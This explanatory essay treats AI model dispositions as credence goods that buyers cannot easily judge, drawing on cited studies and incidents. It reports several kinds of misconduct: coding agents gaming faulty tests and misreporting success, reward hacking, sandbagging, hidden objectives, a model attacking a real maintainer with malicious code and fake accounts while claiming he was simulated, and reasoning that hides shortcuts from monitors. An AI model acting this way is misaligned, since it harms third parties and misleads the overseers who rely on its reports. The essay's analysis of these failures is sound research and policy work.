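# AI Model Dispositions as Credence Goods: The Economics of Hidden Quality

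## Hidden quality and what a model's disposition is

A credence good is a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot reliably judge even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatments are the usual examples. A driver whose car runs again still does not know whether the part the mechanic replaced was worn out. Economists have studied such goods since the 1970s as part of their work on trade in which the seller knows more than the buyer. Some researchers now apply the same theory to artificial intelligence, because buyers find much of an AI model's quality hard to check. A model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave, including in situations that nobody has yet observed, may be the hardest to check.

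Suppose a software firm spends two weeks trying out two coding agents, AI models that write and test code on their own. Both finish every task, pass all the automated tests, and write clear reports, so the firm takes the cheaper one. Some months later, with a release due the next day, a programmer mistakenly writes a test that passes only if the code gives a wrong answer. One of the agents would leave that test failing and report the error, while the other would break correct code to make the test pass and then report that all tests pass. The firm could not have seen this difference during the trial, because none of the trial's tests were wrong.

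In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They instructed the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and added that a task counts as accepted when all tests pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the bad test in 238 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, mostly by rewriting the solution to fit the bad test. Only 27% of the cheating attempts ended in a report that clearly explained the conflict. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped a rule that the specification required and truthfully reported that "all five tests pass".

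Pressure mattered less than the story of the looming release suggests. Ozer and Nti ran every model on every task with no pressure, with a message that it had failed repeatedly, and with a threat of shutdown. The combined effect of the two kinds of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the three models that cheated did so in 68% of attempts with no pressure. One could defend these models, because an instruction to accept a task only when every test passes is ambiguous if a test is wrong. Ozer and Nti checked this by adding a sentence that gave the specification priority and asked for a report of any conflict. No model cheated in the 280 further attempts, which covered seven models. The silence in the reports is harder to excuse, and only a buyer who already knew about the problem would have known to add that sentence.

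Larger jobs leave more room for hidden differences. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks that ranged from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature alone, but not a second set that combined the same features, as real use would. Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, while their scores on the hidden ones varied widely. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two scores as reward hacking, the practice of raising a measured score without doing what the score stands for. This is too broad, because an agent that lacks the skill to make the parts of a large system work together would show the same gap without gaming anything, and stronger models did show smaller gaps. The experiment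 is good evidence that equal trial scores can conceal unequal quality, but weaker evidence about what the agents tend to do when they have a choice.

### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way under given conditions, including conditions that have not yet occurred. The word comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a glass vase, which is fragile because it would shatter or crack if dropped or knocked. Philosophers call the knock a "stimulus condition" and the cracks a "characteristic manifestation". A vase that sits on a shelf and never breaks is still fragile. Likewise, the agent that would fake a result had that tendency throughout the firm's trial.

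*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities, roughly what this section calls dispositions, as what it tends to do. GPT-5.6 Sol could easily have written the correct function but wrote a wrong one because a test rewarded it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to jobs but is biased about gender or age, so it makes unfair assignments although it could make better ones.

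They also give the distinction a mathematical form. With a capability, more is never worse: the chance of success on a task climbs as the ability rises. With a propensity, success requires neither too little nor too much, so the chance of success is shaped like a hill:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's position on a scale, such as one from reckless to timid. The task goes well in the band between l and u. The parameter a sets how steeply success falls off at the edges of the band, and A scales the peak to 1. The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. As u goes to infinity, the last factor approaches 1, leaving the ordinary capability curve.

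One of their examples shows how a trial can miss a tendency altogether. A model with a slight preference for red must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $200, the model picks blue and appears to have no bias. If the blue pot holds only $101, the preference leads the model to pick red, the wrong answer. A buyer who tests only choices like the first learns nothing about the preference, no matter how many the trial includes.

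A single output, or even a long run of good ones, is not a disposition. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) points out that the same compliant answer can come from a stable grasp of the relevant value, a habit tied to signs of being under evaluation, a shortcut that happens to earn reward, or deliberate deception. These causes produce the same behaviour in the sampled cases and different behaviour elsewhere. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown. The model may have little tendency to preserve itself, or it may only tend to leave alone any process that people have set up. In the second case, a threat to its existence that does not look like a shutdown procedure could bring out quite different behaviour.

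*EigenBench* (2025) reports a test of five language models, each prompted to adopt five personas, including "utilitarian", "empathetic" and "corporate". The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in value alignment scores, and the underlying model accounted for the other 21%. Some of a model's character therefore persists across prompts, but much of its behaviour depends on what its deployers have written, which is why the definition above includes the words "under given conditions". Claiming that a model "is honest" without specifying conditions is close to meaningless as a description of a product.

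Finally, a model's disposition is different from its developer's stated policy. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written "constitution", a list of principles from sources that include the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, as Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. Such a document records what the developer wants, and training on it helps shape what the model does, but the disposition is whatever the training actually produced. A model's statements about itself call for the same caution. Before the coding tasks, Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 workplace dilemmas and asked whether it would take a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol declined in all 200, then cheated in 86% of the coding attempts. The size of the mismatch is uncertain because the dilemmas and coding tasks were different in kind and few models were tested, but asking the model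 what it would do was no substitute for watching it work.

### Developers, providers and buyers

The developer trains a model, the provider runs it and sells access, and the buyer pays for it or uses it. Often one firm is both developer and provider, as Anthropic is when it sells access to Claude directly. The chain can also be longer. Kahn describes how the design software company Figma built a product, Figma Make, on top of Claude. Figma buys from Anthropic and is a provider to the designers who use Figma Make, and those designers are one step further from anyone who knows how the model was made.

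Theories of hidden quality center on an expert, someone who knows what the customer needs or is getting. In AI, either the developer or the model can fill this role. The developer is an expert when it sells a model, because it has seen the training and the internal tests, while the buyer has seen a price, a few benchmark scores and perhaps a trial. The model is a kind of expert when it advises a user, since it decides what work a problem needs, does the work and then reports on it, much as a mechanic inspects a car, repairs it and writes the bill. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) cites 2022 experiments by Biermann and colleagues in which people saw algorithmic advice as a credence good even after repeated use.

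The comparison with the mechanic fits the developer better than the model. Like the mechanic, a developer earns money from a sale and can weigh the profit from cutting a corner. GPT-5.6 Sol earned nothing when it fitted its code to a faulty test. Its behavior came from its training and instructions, so a theory that predicts sellers' conduct from their profits applies to the model only indirectly, through the developer who chose how to train it. Zhang and colleagues also note that a firm running an AI service, unlike a doctor, might not tailor what it supplies to each customer.

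### How hidden quality can spoil a market

In economics, information asymmetry means that one party to a trade knows something relevant that the other does not. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, apply the term to the gap between those who design and deploy AI systems and their users, who often cannot verify the systems' quality before or after use. They add that providers generally have reason to publish favourable information and withhold the rest.

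When buyers cannot observe quality, a market can fail even if everyone acts rationally. Suppose a firm would pay $100 for a coding agent that reports faulty tests honestly and $60 for one that fakes results, and that the honest agent costs the developer $30 per customer and the dishonest one $10. The honest agent is the better one to make, since its value exceeds its cost by $70 rather than $50. But if firms cannot tell the two apart, a developer who charges $100 earns $70 on the honest agent and $90 on the dishonest one. Firms can work this out, so they refuse to pay more than $60. At that price the developer earns $30 on the honest agent and $50 on the dishonest one, so nobody makes the honest one and $20 of value per customer is lost. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market was the first famous demonstration that uncertainty about quality can reduce trade between rational people.

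The example assumes that the firm never finds out which agent it has, that it deals with the developer only once, and that the developer cares only about profit. These are strong assumptions, and much of the dispute about AI is over how closely they hold.

### Will competition reward alignment?

Many people in the industry think competition should push developers to train models that follow people's real intentions, which is roughly what AI researchers mean by alignment. Buyers want models that do what they are asked, and businesses are wary of products they cannot predict. An agent that leaks a customer's data or fakes test results costs its owner money. A developer that aligns its models should therefore sell more than one that does not. On this view, safety research pays for itself, because the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product.

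Anthropic's founders have made the case most openly. "Businesses value trust and reliability," its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn, who reported that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the software company towards Anthropic because they found Claude more secure. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, thinks the question that wins customers is "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" In the tests by Ozer and Nti, the models that refused to cheat were the two Claude models, which fits the argument. Yet Kahn also found that Claude won business largely because it performed better than its rivals at tasks such as coding. Buyers can see that capability, so the company's growth is weak evidence of how much they pay for dispositions.

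Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has since qualified the claim. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, she said that commerce and safety had aligned until recently ("It's actually really good for business to be safe"). She said there was now a tension over time, because the company had held back its Mythos class of models to reduce the risk of cyberattacks while customers were asking for them.

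The objection to the optimistic argument is that buyers can reward only what they can see. Commercial pressure makes a developer ensure that its model appears to do what users want, but buyers can't tell from the situations they observe whether it actually does. The firm with the faulty test might answer Jensen's question by looking only at the test results. The agent that cheated then appears to have done what it was asked, while the honest agent handed over work with a failing test. A manager who never reads the agents' reports might well prefer the agent that cheated.

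Zhang and colleagues model buyers who compare a reliable but slower AI service with a faster, less reliable one. Buyers perceive the reliable service's advantage as λv − ℓ, where v is the actual value of its reliability, ℓ is the loss from its slowness, and λ is the share of users who can understand the evidence of reliability. Only v is multiplied by λ, because everyone notices the delay. If reliability is worth $10, the delay lowers the service's value by $3, and one user in five understands the evidence, the reliable service is actually worth $7 more than the faster one, but the market values it at $1 less.

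A lot then depends on how much of a model's disposition someone can observe, and at what cost. The main run of Ozer and Nti's experiment, 600 attempts by five models, cost $14.23. This is encouraging, because it means that checking for the cheat is almost free once someone has thought of the faulty test. Järviniemi and colleagues had more difficulty finding what they call unsanctioned behaviour, such as an AI assistant suppressing a message that recommends its own discontinuation. Their first tests typically found no cases, and they had to alter the test scenarios deliberately to get enough to study. An ordinary buyer would have stopped after the first tests and been reassured.

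Several questions from the economics of hidden quality bear on this disagreement. Which of a model's qualities can a buyer judge before paying, which only after use, and which not even then? Can the developer itself observe the dispositions of the model it sells? Do doubts about quality drive careful developers out of the market, and does it matter whether the kind of model or the effort that went into it is hidden? How often do mechanics, doctors and taxi drivers cheat customers who know less than they do, and how much do liability and proof of the work done restrain them? Do AI developers face the same restraints, and if not, what sort of market should one expect?

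## Search, experience and credence qualities of an AI model

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. Buyers can judge a search quality before purchase, for example by trying on a coat to check its fit, but they can judge an experience quality only after purchase. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give wine as an example of a good with experience qualities, and note that Nelson also had a class of ordinary goods, such as petrol, whose characteristics everybody already knows.

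Three years later, Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a class for qualities that use does not reveal. They defined credence qualities as those that, "although worthwhile, cannot be evaluated in normal use" and can be assessed only with further, costly information (quoted in Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023, *Contesting Fake News*). Their example was the removal of an appendix. The operation helps only if the organ was diseased, which a patient who feels well afterwards cannot tell but a laboratory could determine by examining the tissue. Because the definition depends on the cost of checking, a quality that one buyer must take on trust may be easy for another to check.

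Most products have qualities of all three kinds. A buyer of organic wine sees the price on the shelf, learns the taste at dinner, and never finds out whether the grower used pesticides. An early review, *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), recommended applying Nelson's classes to attributes instead of whole goods. This suits AI models well, since the same model may write a birthday poem and edit a bank's software.

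### Two meanings of "credence good"

Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways, and Dulleck and colleagues trace both to Darby and Karni. In most work on mechanics and doctors, buyers do not know what they need but do notice the result, such as whether the car runs again. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, stress that too little service leaves the problem unsolved, while too much adds nothing the customer can perceive. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, also make explicit that the same seller diagnoses the problem and sells the repair, because doing both together is cheaper.

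Other economists use the term for goods whose buyers know what they want but can't observe what they got or any effect of it. The standard example is tuna caught without harming dolphins, which tastes the same as other tuna. Organic food and low-emission electricity are also common examples. The seller of such a good doesn't diagnose what the buyer needs, and the risk is a false label. The two meanings also differ in how buyers value extra quality. A driver gains nothing from a bigger repair than the car needed, whereas a shopper who wants dolphin-safe tuna would always prefer a fishing method that kills fewer dolphins.

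An AI model can be a credence good in both senses. Suppose a woman asks a model about her headaches, and it recommends an eye test and a brain scan. She has both, and the headaches stop. She is then in the driver's position, because she knows that she feels better but not whether she needed the scan. The model's honesty is a credence quality in the other sense, as with the tuna. She wants a model that tells her the truth even when she would prefer to hear something else, but a false reassurance reads just like a true one, and she may never notice how it affected her.

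A false dolphin-safe label on tuna harms dolphins, while a dishonest answer from a model can harm the buyer. *Credence attributes*, published by the consumer affairs agency of the Australian state of Victoria, notes that some food claims shoppers cannot check concern a public good, but that many shoppers want food free of antibiotics or pesticides for their own health. A model's dispositions divide in the same way. A firm gains directly from a coding agent that does not fake test results, but it gains almost nothing from a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital's network, because the hospital and its patients get nearly all the benefit. Many buyers would pay little for that refusal even if they could observe it, so better information alone would not create much demand for it.

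### From price to conduct in a crisis

The price per token (a unit of text a few characters long) is a search quality, since providers usually publish it. The total cost of a job is an experience quality, because it also depends on how many tokens the model uses, which the buyer learns from the bill. Whether the job needed that many tokens is a credence question.

Speed and tone are experience qualities that free trials have turned into search qualities. Anyone can find out in ten minutes whether a model answers quickly and whether its tone is irritating.

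Coding skill is harder to classify. For small jobs, such as a script that renames a thousand photographs, the buyer learns the quality at first use. Larger programs can have hidden faults, such as the ones Zhao and colleagues exposed by testing features in combination. A customer would notice some of those faults in the first week, but others would stay hidden for years until someone used two particular features together.

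Factual reliability is an experience quality when users eventually learn whether an answer was true, and a credence quality when they don't. Someone given the wrong opening time for a shop finds out on arrival. A mistake in the summary of a 200-page contract comes out only if there is a dispute, and a wrong date in an essay on a medieval king may never come out. Users can judge a model on the answers they are able to check and assume that it does as well on the rest. This is sensible unless the model makes more mistakes on obscure subjects, which users are also least able to check.

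The security of code that a model writes is a credence quality for most people who ask for it. A login page can admit every genuine customer and also admit anyone who types a database command into the name field. Trying out the page shows only that customers can log in. An owner without training doesn't know which protections the page needs and cannot see which ones it has. Even a break-in may go unnoticed, because a thief who copies the customer list leaves the original in place.

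Flattery is an odd case because the user reads every word of it but can't tell whether it is deserved. When a model tells a student that a weak essay is excellent, the pleasant experience may make the model seem like a better judge than it is. Using the model then gives the buyer a misleading signal, which is worse than none. A student who thinks to check can easily do so by submitting the essay again as a rival's work and comparing the two verdicts.

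Honesty under pressure and conduct in rare, high-stakes situations are the hardest qualities for a buyer to observe, because ordinary use seldom creates the conditions that would reveal them. The firm whose trial missed the difference between two coding agents also could not have learned what an agent with access to its payment system would do if it discovered that a manager was stealing.

### An experiment with algorithmic advice

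Researchers can test how well people judge the quality of a machine's advice. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, paid 1,263 online workers to estimate the number of dots in a picture, over 16 rounds. The pictures had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. Participants entered a guess, saw the picture again with an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their guess. An exact answer earned 15 cents, and the bonus shrank with every dot of error. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches at the edges of the picture and scaled up. Its estimate was always too low because the dots were denser in the centre.

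Biermann and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group received only the estimates. A second also saw an explanation of how the algorithm worked, with the three patches drawn on the picture. A third saw the correct number after each round, and the fourth saw both the explanation and the correct numbers.

People who received only the algorithm's estimates moved towards them, on average, in all 16 rounds, and showed no sign of learning to correct for the algorithm's error. Some noticed that the estimates were too low, but another wrote, "I figured that it was overestimating". Biermann and colleagues concluded that people perceive algorithmic advice as a credence good.

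Following the algorithm was a good policy for most of these people, so this conclusion needs some care. In the first round, the picture held about 1,600 dots, the algorithm estimated about 600 and a typical participant guessed about 400 (converted from the logarithms in the paper). The clearest losers were participants whose guesses lay between the algorithm's estimate and the truth, because they also moved towards the algorithm and so away from the right answer. But nobody in this group ever learned a right answer, so they had only their own poor guesses to judge the advice by. The experiment shows that people cannot assess advice by comparing it with their own opinion, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title.

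The other groups show the effect of extra information. The table gives the average error of the final guesses, first as the difference between the logarithms of the guess and the true number, and then as the factor by which a typical guess was wrong.

| Information received | Average error (logarithm) | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's estimate only | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| Estimate and explanation | 1.26 | 3.5 |
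| Estimate and correct answer after each round | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| All three | 0.79 | 2.2 |

The explanation made people rely on the algorithm less, and their guesses got worse. They could tell that the estimate was too low but not by how much, and they had nothing better to put in its place. Seeing the correct answers helped a good deal, but Biermann and colleagues point out that this does not prove people had learned to judge the algorithm, because the answer to one round is also a good starting point for guessing the next.

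In *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), a revised version of the paper, the researchers moved the claim about credence goods to an appendix and warned that such results depend heavily on the task. They also found that about 6% of final guesses were below 100, many of them zero, and that these low guesses were more common among people who had seen the explanation. Excluding them reduced the estimated harm from the explanation, so the researchers now claim only that the explanation did not help.

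The revision also reported on 302 more participants, who received the explanation and the answers. In half of their rounds the dots were spread evenly, which made the algorithm accurate. The participants followed it more closely in these rounds than in the others, and its accuracy in these rounds did not lead them to trust it more in the other rounds. With an explanation and regular answers, the accuracy of the advice behaved much like an experience quality.

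People may also pay for advice whose quality they have misjudged. In two experiments, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026, *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*) offered participants stock price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and other participants. Participants were willing to pay the most for the algorithms' forecasts, although these were no better than the others, and they paid more than the advice was worth to them.

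Neither study concerns dispositions directly, and accuracy is easier to judge than dispositions are. A researcher can show participants the right answer for a dot picture at the end of the round, but nobody can show users how a model would have behaved in a conversation they didn't have.

### Three hard cases

Experts can see some flaws that other people can't. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem, and they cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. The gap may partly reflect differences in health or attitudes to surgery, but it fits the idea that surgeons are more careful with patients who can check their advice. Likewise, a security engineer who reads the login page's code may spot the flaw in a minute, but a florist who asked the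 same model for a website will not.

The florist may still be better off than the Swiss patient. A surgeon can treat a colleague differently from a stranger, but a provider often sells the same model to everyone, so a complaint from the engineer can improve the florist's code too. This protection is limited because providers also sell different models at different prices, and experts mostly check the things they need. It also covers only flaws that appear in the output. The engineer can read the code that an agent wrote today but can't see what it would have written if a test had been wrong.

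A defect that shows itself once, in a disaster, is harder to classify. Strictly speaking it is an experience quality, since use does reveal it. But learning that a wine is bad costs the buyer one bottle, and the lesson is useful for the next purchase. Suppose that an agent destroys a company's records in one task out of 10,000, and that a firm gives it 500 tasks a year. The chance that the firm sees even one such failure in a year is

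1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 5%

The other 95% of firms use a dangerous product for a year without trouble, so for any single firm the product's safety is in practice a credence quality. A thousand firms using it would see about 50 disasters a year. The market as a whole could therefore learn of the defect if the victims traced the cause and made it public, but many firms would prefer not to disclose that they had lost their records.

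Pooling experience in this way works only if failures are spread over time. Copies of one model share the same dispositions, so if the tendency appears only under an unusual condition that affects every customer at once, such as the failure of a large cloud service, all thousand firms could lose their records on the same day, with no earlier case to learn from.

Buyers notice over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests, much more easily than the opposite fault, a missing safeguard. A nurse who asks for the highest safe dose of a painkiller and gets a refusal notices immediately. If the model wrongly refuses one harmless request in 200, someone who sends 1,000 such requests a year gets about five refusals and may complain or switch to a competitor. The same person never asks for help with a cyberattack, so they don't learn whether the model would give it. The people who do find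 out are mostly attackers, who have an incentive not to report it.

A developer that listens only to its customers will therefore hear far more about safeguards that are too strict than about safeguards that are too weak. Refusals correspond to the delay in Zhang and colleagues' formula, since both are the drawback that everyone notices. There is some pressure in the other direction, because journalists and hobbyists publish examples of models that agreed to something dreadful, and a firm whose chatbot talks to the public has good reason to fear this. Some refusals are also hard to notice, because a model may leave the risky part out of an answer without mentioning it, and the user will assume the answer is complete.

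### Which qualities are credence qualities, and for whom

The next table compares a person with no relevant expertise with a firm whose engineers test models and read their output.

| Attribute | Person without expertise | Firm with engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | Search | Search |
| Speed and tone | Search, given a free trial | Search |
| Coding skill on small jobs | Experience | Search, after a trial |
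| Coding skill on large systems | Credence | Experience, often late |
| Factual reliability | Experience if the truth comes out, otherwise credence | Experience, if staff check a sample of answers |
| Security of generated code | Credence | Experience, at the cost of expert review |
| Flattery | Credence | Search, with paired tests |
| Over-refusal | Experience | Search |
| Missing safeguards | Credence | Credence, unless it pays people to attack the model |
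| Honesty under pressure | Credence | Credence, until someone thinks of the right test |
| Conduct in rare, high-stakes situations | Credence | Credence |

A buyer with enough expertise and money can check most of these attributes, so for that buyer they are no longer credence qualities. Expertise and money help less with dispositions, especially those in the last two rows, because knowing a subject helps a buyer judge work the model has already done. To learn what the model would do under other conditions, someone has to create those conditions or examine the model's internals or training. Everyone, including the developer, may be unable to do this reliably, whereas Darby and Karni's mechanics and doctors could at least see what the customer needed.

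## Who can observe a model's dispositions

The pessimistic view of AI markets often rests on the premise that buyers can never observe a model's dispositions. That premise covers four separate questions: whether the buyer can see a disposition in ordinary use, whether the developer can see it using its records and tests, whether anyone can see it, and whether someone who has seen it can prove it to a third party, such as a court or another customer. The classification of qualities above showed that expertise changes the answer for some attributes. For dispositions, the answer also depends heavily on whether a bad tendency appears rarely or only under a condition that has not yet arisen.

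### How much ordinary use can show

Suppose a model fails once in a million uses. A firm that uses it 10,000 times has a clean record with probability

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 99%

The clean record still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean uses is (1 − p)^n. If we set this chance at 5%, p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean uses, the firm can be fairly confident that the model fails less than three times in 10,000, but that limit is 300 times the actual rate of one in a million. Lowering the limit to the actual rate would take three million clean uses, or 82 years at 100 a day.

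A provider is much better placed to observe failures. If a billion people each make one request a day, the same model fails about 1,000 times a day. The provider may have a record of every failure, but it still has to find them. Suppose its automatic monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. Each day the monitor flags 900 real failures and about a million harmless requests, so staff would have to read about 1,100 flagged records for each failure they find.

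Anthropic had to search its own records in this way in 2026, after Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company came across some that the scan had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The developer could observe the behaviour, but it overlooked one incident for months and needed a search 3,400 times larger to be reasonably sure that there were no more.

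All these calculations assume that future uses will resemble past ones. A model's failure rate in use is the chance that some condition arises, multiplied by the chance that the model fails under that condition. If the condition has never arisen, a model that would always fail under it will still have a clean record, even with a billion users.

Testers can observe a disposition that appears only under a rare condition by creating that condition, as Ozer and Nti did by putting a faulty test into every task. If only one programming task in 10,000 contained such a test, GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat about once in 11,600 tasks at its cheating rate of 86%.

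### Searching for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tests whether skilled people can find a disposition when nobody tells them what it is. The researchers, who worked largely at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. The model would not disclose this objective. The researchers gave it documents describing 52 supposed quirks of these graders, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited the others, which suggests a general tendency rather than a list of habits.

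Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

A buyer has about as much access as the fourth team and less reason to look, since the teams knew there was something to find. With only four teams, though, differences in skill or luck may explain part of the result. The objective was also easier to find than a natural one would be, because the researchers had described it in training documents that the other teams could search. Training data would not contain such a description of a disposition that emerged by accident.

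Searchers did worse in a later exercise, which AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, published in December 2025. It tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. One group of researchers prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second group could not reliably tell which ones. Training a model on a correct demonstration of the task did bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

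### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, one disposition of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came to light by accident. AISI had given the model a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit Claude's hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

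The maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. SC Media reports that an outsider had warned the maintainer about the code, and that the agent then used another fake account to discredit him. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that its security team, rather than Anthropic or a customer, made the discovery when it noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode for AISI. During long tasks, an agent works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the agent continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

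After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. For three of the six, this gap between answers and actions was much less clear when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. Like Ozer and Nti's workplace dilemmas, the replays suggest that a model's answers are a poor guide to how it will act on a long task.

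Mythos 5 often justified its actions by writing that the maintainer was simulated. It frequently cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the agent to carry on. Anthropic had concluded from an earlier incident that its own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the false reasoning made the actions look legitimate. A developer can therefore have a full record of a model's bad behaviour and reasoning and still overlook the behaviour.

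To learn whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
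| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack if the job were easier. A buyer who saw only the scores would rate them equally. The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also matters, because Anthropic had judged the two roughly comparable in its own behavioural tests. Those tests covered much more than hacking, and Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to finish AISI's challenges, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, Anthropic's general assessment gave little warning of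 a tendency that appeared in most runs under the right conditions.

### Models that recognise a test

The newer Claude models may have low rates because their dispositions are better, or because of evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and correctly identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models recognised the test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

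XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point. Both had far better access than any buyer, including to the models' full reasoning, but the evidence did not settle the question.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. The model may attack because it has concluded that nothing around it is real and nobody can get hurt. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the responses to its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence. In July, Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated, but the target was a real person.

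More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real use. But realism doesn't remove every doubt. In November 2025, AISI found no sabotage of safety research by three Claude models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success.

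Buyers can sometimes learn about a model's dispositions before they pay for it. AISI built its simulations after the July incident and used them to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. On 28 September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Within about two months of the incident, buyers could check for free a disposition that few people had thought to look for. The result covers one kind of misconduct in one kind of task, and the researchers offer no evidence on how far it extends to others.

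### Reading the model's reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they act or answer. It is imperfect, because nobody can be sure that the text matches what produced the behaviour, but AISI's researchers considered it crucial to understanding the incident. Training can make this reasoning much less useful as evidence.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that counted only the admitted shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. Such a penalty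 would also suit a developer that wanted good figures to publish.

### Proving a disposition to someone else

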